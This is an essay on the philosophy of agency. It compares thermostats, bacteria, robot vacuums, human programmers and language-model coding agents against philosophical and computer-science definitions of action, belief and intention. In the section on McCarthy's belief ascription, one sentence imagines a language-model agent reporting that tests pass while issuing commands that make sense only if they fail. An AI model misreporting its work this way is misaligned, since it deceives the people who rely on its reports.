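# What makes something an agent, and do concepts made for people and animals fit artificial agents?

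## What is being asked when we ask whether something is an agent?

An agent is a system that acts, rather than one that things merely happen to, and agency is the capacity, or set of capacities, that makes it an agent. Philosophers have mostly used these words for people. Some biologists apply them to bacteria, and engineers apply them to thermostats, robots and, most often now, software built around large language models. These groups may not mean the same thing. In May 2026, the research consortium IVADO held a symposium on whether they do, and its panels of philosophers and AI researchers did not agree on an answer (Facal, 2026, *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*).

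In the broadest sense of the word, any two things that affect each other can be said to act on each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* points out that this makes almost everything an agent, so this sense is too broad to be interesting. The same encyclopedia's *Action* gives the example of a fire burning a log. The fire is active and the log passive, but ants building a nest or a cat stalking a bird act in a sense that the fire does not. The dispute about agency is over what the ants and the cat have that the fire lacks, and what else has it.

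### Doing and happening

Two people go off the same cliff into the sea. One dives and the other slips. Once they are in the air, the same gravity pulls on both, and a camera that tracked only their centres of mass might record much the same curve. Yet diving is something the first person does, while falling is something that happens to the second. In a variant from *The Problem of Action*, a set of philosophy lecture notes, one person trips and falls down a flight of stairs. Another, who has noticed the sympathy this attracts, expertly throws himself down the stairs so that it looks like another accident.

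The difference is hard to name. Gravity powers the descent in both cases, so it cannot be that the diver supplies the energy. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde raise the same difficulty in *Defining Agency* with a gliding bird. The wind carries the bird, which moves its wings only slightly, yet gliding towards a target certainly looks like an action. Starting inside the body is not enough to make a movement an action either. The tremor of Parkinson's disease, another of their puzzle cases, starts in the patient's nervous system, but few people would call it something the patient does.

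A better clue is what would have happened with a different intention. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) proposed calling a machine's output a deliberate action if the output would have been different had the machine's intentions been different. This test correctly distinguishes the diver, who would have stayed at the top of the cliff with another intention, from the faller, who would have gone over regardless. But applying the test requires assuming that the thing being tested has intentions, and people disagree about whether a bacterium or a program does.

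The philosopher Harry Frankfurt, whose reasoning *Frankfurt's Argument from Spiders* reconstructs, held that a spider can also be active or passive with respect to the movements of its body, and that this is the same contrast as in people. Barandiaran and Egbert (2014), in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, add a second clue, which applies even to bacteria. A bacterium can fail to move up a sugar gradient, but it makes little sense to say that a planet has failed to follow its orbit. Philosophers call this openness to success or failure by some standard *normativity*, and it also distinguishes a dive, which a diver can botch, from a slip.

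### The vocabulary of action

Most of the terms in the debate come from explanations of human conduct. An *action* is something an agent does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a standard conception, going back to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, on which an event is an action if the agent does it intentionally under at least one description. If someone turns on a light and alerts a burglar without intending to, alerting the burglar is still their action, because it is the same event as turning on the light, which they did intentionally.

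A *goal* is the state of affairs that behaviour tends towards and can succeed or fail in reaching, whether or not anything inside the system represents that state. A *belief* is a state of taking the world to be a certain way, and a *desire* is a state of wanting it to be a certain way. Davidson explained actions by pairing a belief with a desire. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Larry goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut and believes he can get one there.

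However, a person can want something and know how to get it without acting. Someone may want clean teeth and know that this takes a visit to the dentist, yet do nothing about it for months. They lack an *intention*, a goal or plan that an agent is committed to and does not reconsider at every moment. Philosophers disagree about whether an intention is a distinct mental state or some combination of belief and desire.

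These definitions fit Larry easily. They fit other candidates less well, and it helps to have a few candidates in view.

### Five cases

A thermostat compares the temperature of a room with a setting that a person chooses, and switches the heating on or off. It responds to only one measurement, in only two ways, and anyone can open it and see how it works.

A bacterium such as *Escherichia coli* swims towards sugar, although it cannot steer. It swims roughly straight for a few seconds at most before the jostling of the fluid turns it off course, then tumbles and sets off in a new, random direction. It swims for longer between tumbles when it senses that the sugar concentration is rising, so its random walk drifts towards the sugar. *Molecular autonomous agents* (Kauffman, 2003) takes this as the model case of a physical system that acts "on its own behalf". Physics, as Kauffman puts it, has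 only happenings, but it becomes natural to describe the bacterium as doing things.

A good robot vacuum cleaner learns a map of a room by moving around it, starts up periodically to check the floor for dust, and runs or stops depending on what it finds. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) contrast it with a particle of dust that drafts blow around the same room. The two paths may look alike, but only the vacuum cleaner uses outside information and internal resources to get something done. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that it has some claim to being an agent, as long as we keep its limits in mind.

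Almost everyone agrees that an adult human is an agent, and adult humans are also the most complex case. One example is a programmer whose employer has asked her to fix some software. She has beliefs about the code, wants to be home by six, and intends to finish the repair first. She can also reflect on her motives and wish she had different ones, an ability that Frankfurt thought distinguishes people from other agents.

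The remaining case is a language-model agent with the same repair job. A large language model is a program, trained on a great deal of text, that takes in a text (the *prompt*) and generates a continuation. On its own, it only produces text. To make an agent, engineers connect the model in a loop with an ordinary program that can run commands. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the version used in Codex, OpenAI's coding product. The surrounding program assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a note about the working folder and the user's request. The model then outputs either a message to the user or a request for a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the output is a tool request, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop can run for hundreds of rounds, and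 it ends when the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool request.

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the documentation for a competing product, describes how such a loop handles the request "fix the failing tests". The system might run the tests, read the error messages, search for the relevant files, read and edit them, and run the tests again to check the repair. Each result becomes part of the input to the next step, so the system's outputs change what it receives.

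Memory in these systems is mostly the prompt. Codex sends the conversation so far to the model with every request, because it does not rely on the server to keep anything between requests. The model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), so when the history grows too long, the program replaces it with a condensed version. Anthropic's product also keeps a file of notes between sessions and loads up to the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of it at the start of the next one. Apart from such files, a new session starts without the earlier conversation.

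Even the builders use the word "agent" for different parts of this arrangement. At an Anthropic conference in 2025, Hannah Moran, who worked for the company, defined agents as "models using tools in a loop", as recorded by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). Her definition makes the model the agent. Bolin at one point uses the word for the surrounding program that uses the model. The term *language-model agent* is clearest when it covers the whole loop of model, tools, memory and task, since neither the model nor the program around it could repair software alone.

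Agency often accompanies moral responsibility and intelligence, but it is distinct from both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) observes that a self-governing agent who cannot tell right from wrong may do wrong without being to blame. Conversely, the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of action applied to ethics and law* gives the example of negligence law, under which people are held to account for effects that did not result from anything they intentionally did or left undone. An intelligent system need not be an agent. AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins, only makes predictions and does not usually count as one. Chai and Railton, however, grant a modest degree of agency to the larva of a sponge, which swims towards light with only the precursor of a nervous system.

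### Two senses of "autonomous"

Definitions of an agent often include the word "autonomous", and much of the disagreement over artificial agents arises because the word has two senses. *Operational autonomy* means working without step-by-step human direction. *Biological autonomy* means producing and maintaining oneself, and so having needs and norms of one's own. Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007), in *Autonomy*, found both senses, under the names "behavioral" and "constitutive" autonomy, in the literature of artificial life, a field that tries to understand living things by building systems that resemble them.

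The operational sense is awkwardly broad. Froese and colleagues cite a writer for whom an autonomous agent may be "a human or a thermostat", and they note that even remotely controlled Mars vehicles have counted as autonomous. The biological sense has the opposite problem, because it excludes almost everything except organisms, and no robot of the time met it. Writers who start from the operational sense therefore tend to play down the difference between organisms and machines, while those who start from the biological sense tend to treat it as absolute.

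The two kinds of autonomy can vary separately, and Vernon, Lowe and colleagues (2015) draw them as the two axes of a plane in *Embodied cognition and circular causality*. The thermostat, the vacuum cleaner and the language-model agent all have some operational autonomy, and the language-model agent may have a lot of it, but none of them builds or repairs the body or hardware it depends on. The bacterium does this all the time, and so does the programmer. If her employer dictated every keystroke, she would have almost no operational autonomy on that task, but she would still be building and repairing her body.

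This makes it easy for people to talk past one another. Anthropic describes its coding system as working autonomously, meaning that it can carry out dozens of steps without being told each one. Facal reports that at the IVADO symposium, the philosopher Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre objected to calling AI systems agents in the philosophical sense because their goals come from outside them. Both statements can be true. Even after the word is clarified, there is still a real disagreement about which kind of autonomy agency requires, if it requires either.

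Setting one's own goals is hard to classify as either behavioural or biological. Vernon and colleagues count it as behavioural, along with robustness and flexibility, but on the biological view, an organism has goals because it maintains itself. The two camps would disagree about a machine that chose its own targets but did nothing to keep itself in existence.

### Three questions in one

Someone who asks whether the language-model agent is "really" an agent may be asking any of several questions, and answering one may not settle the others.

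Most directly, this is a question about what a system must have, or be able to do, to count as an agent. The criteria considered so far include intentions that make a difference to what happens, a standard by which the activity can fail, and self-maintenance, but these do not all apply to the same systems. The philosopher Jeff Sebo told the IVADO symposium that it is a mistake to treat the question as all-or-nothing. He would distinguish minimal, intentional and rational agency, then ask which capacities matter for the purpose at hand. That seems sensible, but most of the difficulty remains because each level still needs its own criteria.

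Another question is whether one concept covers both natural agents, which arose by evolution and development, and artificial ones, which people designed or trained. Birds and aeroplanes fly by different means, but the same concept of flight applies to both. A laptop in sleep mode is not asleep in the way its owner is, so the word is only borrowed. "Agent", applied to machines, might be like either "fly" or "sleep". Tegan Maharaj, who works on AI safety, argued at the same symposium that many disagreements about AI agency stem from a failure to translate between philosophical and technical vocabularies. To the extent that this is right, more facts about the machines will not settle those disagreements.

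Finally, logicians and computer scientists build formal models in which an agent has beliefs, goals and options, which raises the question of what these models represent. McCarthy gave an early and still useful answer. He thought it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when doing so expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. On this view, even a thermostat can have beliefs. He added that such ascriptions are most straightforward for machines whose structure is known and most useful for those whose structure is largely unknown. The five cases support this. An engineer can easily justify saying that the thermostat believes the room is cold, but learns nothing new by saying it. Ascribing to the language-model agent a belief that the bug is in a certain file may be the quickest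 way to predict its next edit, but that belief is far harder to check against anything inside the agent.

In McCarthy's explanation, concepts like belief belong to an approximate theory of the machine. Some quantities in this theory correspond to quantities in the detailed theory, but others need not. He allowed that even a notion as useful as deliberate action may seem to vanish if we examine it too closely. A logic of agents can therefore be exact and make correct predictions about the repair job without showing that any particular state of the program is a belief.

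## Do the definitions used in computer science separate agents from other programs?

By the early 1990s, the word "agent" had spread from artificial intelligence to networking, robotics and interface design, but nobody could say exactly what it meant. Carl Hewitt, who had introduced an early model of programs that communicate by messages, remarked that the question "What is an agent?" embarrassed people who built agents just as "What is intelligence?" embarrassed AI researchers. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), who reported the remark in *Intelligent agents*, thought that agreement on terminology hardly mattered if people were building useful systems, though they worried that "agent" might become a "noise" term that people misused and that confused researchers. A simple way to test a definition is to check whether it covers a program that nobody wants to call an agent, such as one that calculates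 a company's monthly pay.

### Sensing, acting and taking the initiative

Under the definition in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995), the payroll program does count as an agent. They define an agent as anything that "can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and as acting on that environment through effectors. A robot's sensors might be cameras, and its effectors might be motors. But software has no obvious boundary between itself and its surroundings. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, pointed out that if a program's environment is whatever provides its input and receives its output, and if taking input counts as sensing and producing output as acting, then every program is an agent. The payroll program would sense the hours worked and act by printing payslips.

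Wooldridge and Jennings asked for more. What they called the *weak notion* of agency applies to a computer system with four properties:

- *autonomy*: it operates without direct intervention by people or other systems, and has some control over its actions and internal state;
- *social ability*: it interacts with other agents, and possibly people, through some kind of communication language;
- *reactivity*: it perceives its environment and responds to changes in good time;
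- *pro-activeness*: it takes the initiative in pursuit of goals, instead of only responding.

One of their examples is the "softbot", a software robot whose effectors are commands that move or compress files and whose sensors are commands that list a folder's contents. A language-model agent that repairs code has much the same sensors and effectors.

The payroll program seems not to qualify as an agent, since it waits for someone to run it. But how much initiative a program needs is unclear. Franklin and Graesser wondered whether a payroll program would qualify if it started itself on a certain day of the month, or if it had a graphical interface and a very primitive communication language. Requiring social ability is also odd, because it excludes a robot vacuum cleaner that works alone but includes the same machine once it can exchange messages with another.

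Many AI researchers used a *strong notion* of an agent, in which it has the four properties and people also conceptualise or implement it using concepts that normally apply to humans, such as knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. Implementing a belief means building something into the system that functions as a belief, but conceptualising the system as having beliefs only means describing it that way. Wooldridge and Jennings accepted that people can describe almost anything that way. They cited the computer scientist Yoav Shoham's example of a light switch, which one can coherently treat as a very cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes we want it to. This description is useless because we already understand the switch. They therefore reserved the term "agent" for systems whose simplest consistent description requires such concepts, so whether a system counts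 as an agent depends partly on what other descriptions of it are available.

### A definition designed to exclude the payroll program

To distinguish agents from mere programs, Franklin and Graesser first collected ten definitions then in use. Pattie Maes of MIT required a complex, dynamic environment and a set of goals. A group at Apple required persistence, to exclude subroutines. Barbara Hayes-Roth of Stanford required reasoning, and IBM required some representation of the user's goals. Michael Coen, also at MIT, defined software agents as programs that hold dialogues and negotiate the transfer of information, a definition that has almost nothing in common with the others. José Brustoloni required action in the real world, which excludes software altogether. An eleventh source, the FAQ for a mailing list about software agents, gave no authoritative definition. Franklin and Graesser suspected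 that each definition came from the examples its author had in mind, and admitted that theirs did too.

Franklin and Graesser define an autonomous agent as a system that is situated in an environment and part of it, and that senses and acts on that environment over time. The system acts in pursuit of its own agenda, and its actions affect what it will sense later.

Under the first part of the definition, whether a system is an agent depends on its environment, so a robot whose only sensors are visual is not an agent in the dark. A system that senses and acts does not need anyone else to supply its input or use its output. The payroll program fails the last part because its output does not normally affect what it senses later. It also fails to act over time, since it "runs once and then goes into a coma" until someone calls it again. A spell checker that a writer runs on a finished document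 fails for the same reasons, but one that monitors typing and corrects mistakes as they occur might pass. A bacterium and a thermostat both pass. Franklin and Graesser accepted the thermostat as the kind of strange result that definitions produce in extreme cases.

However, small changes would make the payroll program meet the definition. If it read the running totals it wrote last month, and a timer started it on the 28th, its output would affect its later input and it would keep going month after month. It would still be idle most of the time, but so is a vacuum cleaner that turns on periodically to check for dust. Neither change makes the program seem any more like a cat stalking a bird. The definition mainly picks out feedback loops that keep running, and much ordinary software contains them.

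The definition does capture the difference between a language model and a language-model agent. A model that answers one prompt and stops is like the payroll program, because its output doesn't affect what it receives later. When the model runs in a loop as a coding agent, its edits affect the test results it receives next. Each call to the model is still a separate run, so the whole loop, rather than any single call, has continuity over time.

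### Whose agenda?

The requirement that an agent pursue "its own agenda" does not exclude the payroll program, though it sounds like the most demanding part of the definition. Franklin and Graesser allowed an agenda to consist either of evolved drives, as in animals, or of goals "designed in by some other agent", as in software. The payroll program was also designed with a goal, to pay people the right amount. If that is enough, every program written for a purpose has an agenda.

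The clause may still work if it is read as requiring the goal to affect what the system does while it is running. If a simple payroll program prints the wrong amounts, it doesn't respond to the error. A language-model agent can try something else if a repair leaves a test failing, and a thermostat keeps the heating on until the room reaches the setting. On this reading, the thermostat has an agenda and the payroll program does not. It doesn't matter who supplied the goal, which seems right, since the human programmer's employer also gave her the job of fixing the software.

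This is a weak sense of "own", though. In their lecture slides, Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) used the more modest phrase "delegated goal" for the task of biff, a small Unix program that flags incoming email. They treated biff as a trivial agent because its decisions are trivial. People who think agency requires biological autonomy will object that failing to flag a message has no consequences for biff.

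### Floridi and Sanders's levels of abstraction

A definition can also leave goals out. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, wanted to know whether something without a mind could be a source of good or evil, so they chose three criteria that did not mention mental states. *Interactivity* is responding to a stimulus by changing state. *Autonomy* is the ability to change state without a stimulus. *Adaptability* is the ability to change the "transition rules" that determine how the system goes from one state to another.

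A thermostat is interactive, but it switches only when the temperature or the setting changes, and always by the same rule. It therefore fails the tests of autonomy and adaptability, although it met Franklin and Graesser's definition. Autonomy in this sense requires much less than operational or biological autonomy. Even an unstable atom has it, since the atom can decay without anything prompting it, so most exclusions have to come from the adaptability test.

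All three criteria apply only at a chosen *level of abstraction*, which is the set of features an observer takes into account. Menace, a machine for playing noughts and crosses that Donald Michie described in 1961, shows how much the choice of level can matter. It consists of about 300 matchboxes, one for each position it might face, containing coloured beads that stand for possible moves. To choose a move, the operator draws a bead at random from the box for the current position. The operator removes the beads drawn during the game if Menace loses, and adds more of the same colours if it wins or draws.

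Someone who watches Menace play a single game cannot see any change in how it chooses its moves. Over a long series, an observer sees it gradually stop losing, so its rules seem to change and it counts as adaptable. But someone who can look inside the boxes sees that the rule is always to draw a bead at random, and that only the number of beads changes. At that level, Menace is not adaptable, so it is not an agent.

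The same thing happens with a language-model agent whose model stays fixed during a session. A user who corrects it twice may see it start to follow the project's conventions. An engineer who can read the whole prompt sees a fixed function whose output changed because its input now includes the corrections.

*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses this method to argue against the moral conclusion. It separates the user's view from the designer's view and considers a system that runs from a table it cannot modify. The user may be unable to tell this system from a moral agent, but the designer can, and remains fully responsible for what it does. This is a good reason not to settle questions of responsibility from the user's view. It is harder to say whether any level is the right one for deciding that a system is an agent at all.

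### Definitions for language-model systems

Thirty years after Wooldridge and Jennings's warning, Bent (2025) argued in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* that the word had become too vague to be useful. Bent's evidence includes two papers from the same AI conference, both with "agents" in the title. One is about connecting several language models to make medical decisions, and the other is about training systems to play hide and seek and find treasure. Bent also found that companies define the term differently and that policy documents have begun to borrow such definitions.

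Bent proposes three minimum requirements for an agent. It must have a measurable and lasting effect on its environment. It must pursue goals through planning and action over several steps, whether the goals come from inside or outside the system. It must also have "state awareness", an updated representation of its environment that influences its decisions and persists between interactions. Systems that meet these requirements vary along five dimensions: environmental interaction, goal complexity, temporal coherence, learning and autonomy. Bent says the requirements draw partly on Russell and Norvig's 1995 book, and credits it with a list that includes persistence, adaptation to change and the pursuit of goals. None of these three appears in the definition that Franklin and Graesser quoted from the same edition.

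Simple chatbots and basic classifiers do not meet Bent's three minimum requirements for an agent. A standard robot vacuum cleaner does, though it scores low on learning because it cannot improve through experience. Yet Bent excludes older expert systems, which apply fixed rules to a specialist problem, partly because they do not learn. This reason cannot be right, because learning is not one of the three requirements, although expert systems may still fail because they have no effect on their environment.

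Bent treats language models with tools as an edge case whose classification depends on the implementation. The code-repair agent changes files and works through several steps, so it meets the first two requirements. Whether it meets the third depends on whether "interaction" means a single tool call or a whole session, since little carries over between sessions.

Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, lists four properties of such systems: they persist over time, decide when to act, pursue goals, and operate in open environments, where no one has fully modelled in advance what the system might meet or what its tools might do. Foster grants that none of the four is new. Even together, they do not fully explain what has changed, because they leave out how the system arrives at its behaviour.

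Foster's example is a Kubernetes operator, a program that keeps a group of servers in a desired condition. It runs continuously and corrects any departure from that condition without asking anyone, but its developer fixed its *policy*, the rule that takes it from observations to actions, before it started. A language-model agent works out a course of action after it receives the goal, such as the searches, edits and tests needed to repair a particular bug. Foster therefore defines an agent by a goal, a generator of policies, a memory and an interface with the environment. A language model without memory is not an agent on this definition, and neither is a robot that follows a preset path.

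Foster anticipates the objection that a running language model is itself a fixed function from inputs to outputs, so in one sense its policy also existed in advance. Foster replies that the designers did not have to list the relevant behaviours or supply a model of the task. Older planning programs also worked out new sequences of actions, but they searched within a model that engineers had built for them. A language-model agent has to work out as it goes which observations matter, what a tool will do and whether an action can be undone. The difference is real but, as Foster accepts, one of degree. It also depends partly on how much the designers specified, so two systems that behaved identically might be classified differently.

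Taken literally, the definitions give these verdicts on four systems:

| Definition | Thermostat | Payroll program | Language model answering one prompt | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wooldridge and Jennings, weak notion | No | No, if it waits to be run | No | Yes |
| Franklin and Graesser | Yes | No, in its simple form | No | Yes |
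| Floridi and Sanders | No | No | No | Depends on the level of abstraction |
| Bent | No | No | No | Depends on the implementation |
| Foster | No | No | No | Yes |

Most of these definitions separate agents from programs that run once and stop. They disagree about simple controllers, largely because they were written to exclude different things. Franklin and Graesser wanted to exclude the payroll program, and requiring a feedback loop was enough for that. Foster wants to exclude software that already has feedback loops, so the definition has to require more.

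### What the definitions take for granted

Franklin and Graesser complained that Russell and Norvig's definition depends on what "sensing" and "acting" mean, but they used the same words in their own without defining them. This matters once we look beyond software. A forest fire is part of its environment, acts on it over time, and changes the conditions it will meet next by drying out the trees ahead. To exclude it, Franklin and Graesser would have to say that it senses nothing or has no agenda. But a thermostat senses the temperature in that its state depends on the temperature, and the fire's state likewise depends on the wind. To explain why only the thermostat senses anything, we need an account of sensing, and probably of what the sensing is for. The later definitions have the same gap. Foster deliberately leaves open what it takes to satisfy a goal, and Bent requires goal-directed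 behaviour but does not explain what makes something a goal of the system.

The usual reply is that engineers only need a classification that works. Russell and Norvig called the notion of an agent "a tool for analyzing systems, not an absolute characterization". Franklin and Graesser agreed that the issue was usefulness, not truth, and expected any definition of a real-world concept to fail in borderline cases. For many purposes, this is a good reply. Foster wants to know which programs need a spending limit that takes effect before they act, because a program that chooses its own steps can run up a large bill before anyone notices. It can do this whether or not it has goals in the sense that a person does.

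But the reply also limits what anyone can infer from the label. Bent uses the word "agenticness" to avoid making any claim about agency in the philosophical sense. Meeting all of these definitions doesn't show that a program acts in the way the diver does and the person who slips does not, because the definitions rely on a prior understanding of what acting is.

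## Must an agent have beliefs, desires and intentions?

Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what is left over when he subtracts the fact that his arm goes up from the fact that he raises his arm. A sleeper's arm may also go up if someone tickles her, so whatever is left over ought to be what makes raising an arm an action. The definitions used in computer science take for granted that we know what an action is. The most widely accepted answer in philosophy is that the person's wants and beliefs cause the arm to go up. If that is right, a bacterium or a language-model agent acts only if it has something like wants and beliefs, and we need to know what it takes to have them.

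### Davidson's causal theory

Davidson held that every action is intentional under some description. He also held that an action is intentional if the right beliefs and desires cause it in the right way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this causal claim the standard theory of action.

Davidson thought that causes were needed to distinguish the reasons a person acts on from other reasons the person has. Larry, who went to Gus the barber for a haircut, might also have wanted a bottle of cream soda and believed that Gus sold it. Either pair of belief and desire would make sense of the trip. But suppose Larry went only for the haircut. On Davidson's view, this can be true only if the haircut pair caused the trip and the soda pair did not.

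Some philosophers reject the causal theory and explain actions by their purposes instead. They can still distinguish the reason Larry acted on from the one he merely had, by asking what he would have done otherwise. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mary would have eaten her asparagus even if it had not been delicious, but not if it had been unhealthy, so she ate it for her health. Davidson's followers will ask what makes these claims about Mary true, if not the causes of her action. The causal theory remains the majority view.

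Davidson also held that all actions are movements of the body. Taken literally, this means software cannot act, but little in the causal argument depends on it. We can replace the arm movement with a request to run a command and ask the same question about its causes.

### The climber who loses his grip

The phrase "in the right way" leaves a serious problem unsolved. Davidson imagined a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows he could be if he loosened his hold. This thought unnerves him so much that his hands loosen. His belief and desire have caused the movement they would justify, but he did not let go intentionally, and he seems not to have done anything at all. Philosophers call the sequence of causes from his thoughts to the loosening of his hands a *deviant causal chain*.

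Deviance can also occur after the agent has acted. In another of Davidson's examples, a gunman shoots at a man and misses badly, but the shot panics some wild pigs, which trample the man to death. The gunman acted when he fired, but he did not intentionally kill the man, plausibly because the death did not follow his plan. This explanation does not help with the climber, because he never began to act.

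One proposal is that an intention to let go must be the immediate cause of the movement. Another is that the movement must be sensitive to circumstances. Someone letting go on purpose would move his hands differently if the rope turned out to be sticky, and might stop if he noticed a safety latch, whereas someone whose nerves loosened his grip would do neither. Frankfurt thought that what matters is whether the person *guides* the movement while it is happening, and that the mistake was to look only at what comes before it. Davidson himself doubted that anyone could spell out how a movement must be caused to count as intentional, and philosophers still have no agreed solution.

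The problem can also arise for artificial agents. Suppose a language-model agent has to stop a runaway test, and writes such a long plan for stopping it that the computer runs out of memory and the test crashes. The plan caused the test to stop, but the agent never carried out the plan.

Guidance seems the most promising of these repairs, but it is awkward for the theory it is meant to save. A bacterium also adjusts its swimming as it goes, and a thermostat keeps correcting the temperature. If guidance is what the climber lacks, it may be most of what makes something an action, and beliefs and desires may matter only for one kind of guidance.

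### Intention as a third state

Davidson at first thought that to have an intention was to have a suitable belief and desire. He later treated an intention as an unconditional judgement that an action is desirable. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in 1987 that intentions are distinct from both, because they serve a function for creatures with limited time to think that such beliefs, desires and judgements cannot.

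Meyer, Broersen and Herzig (2015), in *BDI Logics*, illustrate Bratman's account with the example of someone who wants to visit Paris in the spring. While this is only a desire, it competes with other desires and may never be acted on. Once they intend to go, they have settled the matter and need not keep comparing Paris with Spain. Nobody has time to work out the best plan afresh at each moment, so an intention is useful only if it is stable. On this account, people normally give up an intention only when they have achieved it, come to believe it is impossible, or give up a further intention that it was meant to serve.

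The intention also prompts more planning. The traveller picks a weekend, decides on the train instead of the plane, books a hotel, and eventually chooses the seven o'clock train over the nine o'clock. Each decision narrows the options worth considering later. The traveller now has no reason to look up flight times and can turn down an invitation for the same weekend without much thought.

It is hard to explain intentions as judgements about what is desirable. Someone can intend to take one of two holidays without thinking it better than the other. Intending something also differs from expecting to bring it about. As Meyer and colleagues point out, a person who intends to go to the dentist and believes that it will hurt does not thereby intend to be in pain. If the visit turned out to be painless, she would not try to get hurt some other way.

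Some philosophers still think that beliefs and desires are enough, and others doubt that there is an important break between intending and doing. Someone making an omelette checks the fridge, buys milk, melts the butter and breaks the eggs, and it is hard to say where the intention ends and the action begins. Sergio Tenenbaum argues that the same rational requirements govern every phase of such a process, which would make a separate state of intention unnecessary.

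 Bratman's case seems strong, but it is a case about agents that plan. The programmer plans her afternoon in this way, and Kaufmann has argued that chimpanzees plan well enough to meet Bratman's conditions. The thermostat and the bacterium settle nothing in advance. A language-model agent may write a list of steps and work through it, but the list is an intention only if it persists and constrains later choices. A cat that scratches the sofa on a whim has no plan either, and it would be strange to deny for that reason that the cat did it. (Logicians have since built formal versions of Bratman's account.)

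### What a thermostat believes

We cannot apply the causal theory to a machine until we know when a machine has a belief. McCarthy chose the thermostat as his test case, partly, he admitted, to be provocative. His thermostat turns the heat off when the room is a degree above the setting, turns it on when the room is a degree below, and otherwise leaves it alone. He ascribed to it three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. It has no beliefs about who won the battle of Waterloo, or even about whether the heat is on. It also doesn't need to understand the concept "too cold", because the structure of the sentence "the room is too cold" belongs to our language and not to the thermostat.

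McCarthy wrote *B(s, p)* for the claim that a machine in state *s* believes the sentence *p*. He then gave criteria for judging the whole assignment *B* at once, instead of one belief at a time:

- the beliefs include fairly obvious consequences of one another, and are as consistent as possible;
- they change in reasonable ways, for instance in response to observations;
- the machine does what it believes will achieve its goals;
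- if it makes assertions, it believes them, unless we also ascribe to it a goal that involves lying;
- of two assignments that explain the same behaviour, the one with fewer beliefs is better.

The last criterion rules out attributing beliefs to stones. Complexity is not one of the criteria. A car is more complicated than a thermostat, but it is hard to find beliefs that would explain anything a car does.

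Ascribing beliefs to a machine can help people repair it. When the upstairs of McCarthy's house became too hot, he considered whether one thermostat wrongly believed that the rooms were cold, or another wrongly believed that the water was cold. Neither was mistaken. A controller had tried to turn off the hot water but couldn't because a valve was stuck.

McCarthy compared finding the right assignment to solving a cryptogram. We can rarely prove that a solution is unique, but two different solutions almost never turn up unless the message is very short. The thermostat's behavior is so simple that more than one assignment fits it. McCarthy noted that one could just as well give it a belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be, and he could not say which version was better. The bacterium's behavior is not much more complex, since a belief that the sugar is increasing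 and a belief that it isn't would explain most of its swimming. A language-model agent gives us far more to go on, including assertions. It could also fail the test, for example by reporting that software tests pass while issuing commands that make sense only if they fail.

### Dennett's intentional stance

McCarthy used a thought experiment to argue that we may need to ascribe beliefs to a machine even when we know exactly how it works. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule about their neighbours, and its patterns can be used to build computers. McCarthy imagined robots made of such patterns that know both the rule and the starting position of their world. They still could not predict one another by simulation, because any simulation inside the grid runs more slowly than the grid itself. He expected, but did not prove, that a successful robot would have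 to ascribe beliefs and purposes to the others.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett removed even this limit in *True Believers*. He imagined Martians who can predict all human behaviour from physics alone. A person who overhears one side of a phone call about bringing the boss home to dinner can predict that a car will soon arrive with two people and perhaps a bottle of wine. The Martians can predict this too, but only through a vast calculation, and the person's success without one would look like a miracle to them. They would be missing real patterns in human affairs. In a passage quoted in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, Dennett says these patterns absorb physical disturbances "that might as well be considered random". For example, if the usual road is closed, the driver takes another and still arrives.

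Dennett's *intentional stance* is a shortcut for predicting what a system will do. We treat the system as rational, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. In the physical stance, we use the laws of physics instead, and in the design stance, we assume that the thing will work as designed. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, quotes Dennett's definition of an intentional system as anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance". This definition requires no further fact about the system's internal workings.

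This can make beliefs sound like convenient fictions. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, replied by comparing them to centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is not a piece of matter, but physicists have good reason to talk about it because it helps them predict things. Dennett's "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost, is the same kind of object but is useless. His more exact criterion is that a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than a list of every detail, whether or not anyone has found that description. Boda (2022), in *Sociophysics*, quotes a blunter test from Dennett, which is whether you can make money betting on the pattern.

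On this test, the programmer has beliefs, since her colleagues could bet profitably on what she will do next. A language-model agent also has beliefs to the extent that such bets pay off, which is an empirical question. The robot vacuum cleaner passes to a modest degree. The thermostat and the bacterium are predictable enough, but hardly "voluminously", because there is little to predict.

### Is this too generous?

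Dennett considered the objection that his view implies that a lectern has beliefs, since it always behaves as if it wanted to stay where it is. He dismissed the lectern for the same reason Wooldridge and Jennings dismissed the light switch, but he was willing to count the thermostat among the simplest things with beliefs. As engineers add sensors and ways of responding to such a system, fewer and fewer interpretations fit its behavior, and he saw no point at which real belief suddenly begins.

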